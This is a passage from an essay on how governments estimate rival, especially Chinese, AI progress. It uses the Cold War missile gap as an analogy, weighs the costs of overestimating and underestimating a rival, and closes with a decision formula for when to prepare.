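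In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report, with a classified annex, on Chinese models. According to the report, American businesses already use these models widely, often in ways that are hard to track, and ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how the models behave. Readers can check the public findings but not the annex, much as Webb's audience could not see the satellite pictures behind his testimony.

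*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a separate intelligence body in case the US government takes over the development of advanced AI. This body would track China's data centres through electricity data, follow chip smuggling and keep lists of important companies and researchers. The people building the American system would have no control over it, because they might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The missile gap supports separating the two groups, although separation would not remove every incentive to exaggerate. The Air Force's intelligence staff did not build missiles, but they worked for a service that wanted more of them.

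### Which mistake costs more?

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also argues that overestimates are dangerous. Several scientists who had built the atomic bomb later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks. A government that wrongly believed it was in a close AI race might likewise accept dangers it would otherwise avoid. The proposal's recent example is the alarm over DeepSeek's R1, whose performance was roughly what existing trends predicted. That episode shows that people can overreact to a real achievement, but it is weak evidence that Westerners usually overestimate Chinese AI. The American government's low figure for Huawei's chips, for instance, was probably an underestimate.

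Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that uncertainty is itself dangerous. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each could enter a war expecting to win. Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead could also tempt a government to strike first. They say China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

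Missiles were also hard to count until CORONA flew. Outsiders can already find many large data centres and trace many chips, so some of the uncertainty about rival AI programmes may shrink in the same way. The quality of an unreleased model will probably remain the hardest thing to estimate.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes another criticism, that the race for AI dominance was originally a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who stood to gain from it. The promoters' interest is a reason to check their claim that there is a race, but it doesn't make the claim false. Webb, for example, wanted money for NASA, but the giant Soviet rocket he described was real.

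People who worry more about underestimating a rival than overestimating it think that losing the race would be far worse than racing unnecessarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, describe this position in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop such AI first.

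The House Homeland Security Committee is worried about a different underestimate. The chairmen recall that another House committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and the country later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen fear that Washington will again notice too late, but they also say that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. These views are compatible, because a model can be eight months behind and still be good enough for millions of customers to depend on. Better estimates of the gap in ability would therefore do little to settle this worry.

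Disagreement about the costs need not distort the estimate. A government should prepare for a danger when:

chance of the danger × harm if unprepared > chance of no danger × cost of needless preparation

If being unprepared would be nine times as harmful as preparing needlessly, preparation is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 10 per cent likely. Analysts can therefore report a probability of about 10 per cent without inflating it, and leave officials to act on it. In 1960 analysts probably let the question of whether to prepare influence their estimate of the danger. Stoertz lists concern about the safety of America's retaliatory forces among the influences on the ICBM estimates. That concern was a good reason to protect the bombers, but it was not evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had.

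The right-hand side of the formula also depends on what the preparation is. Repairing software before a rival can attack it is useful even if the rival turns out to be weak, so underestimating the rival is the worse mistake. Overestimating is more dangerous when the preparation is cutting safety tests to save time or threatening a rival's data centres, because these could do great harm if the rival was never close, and could give it a reason to start racing.
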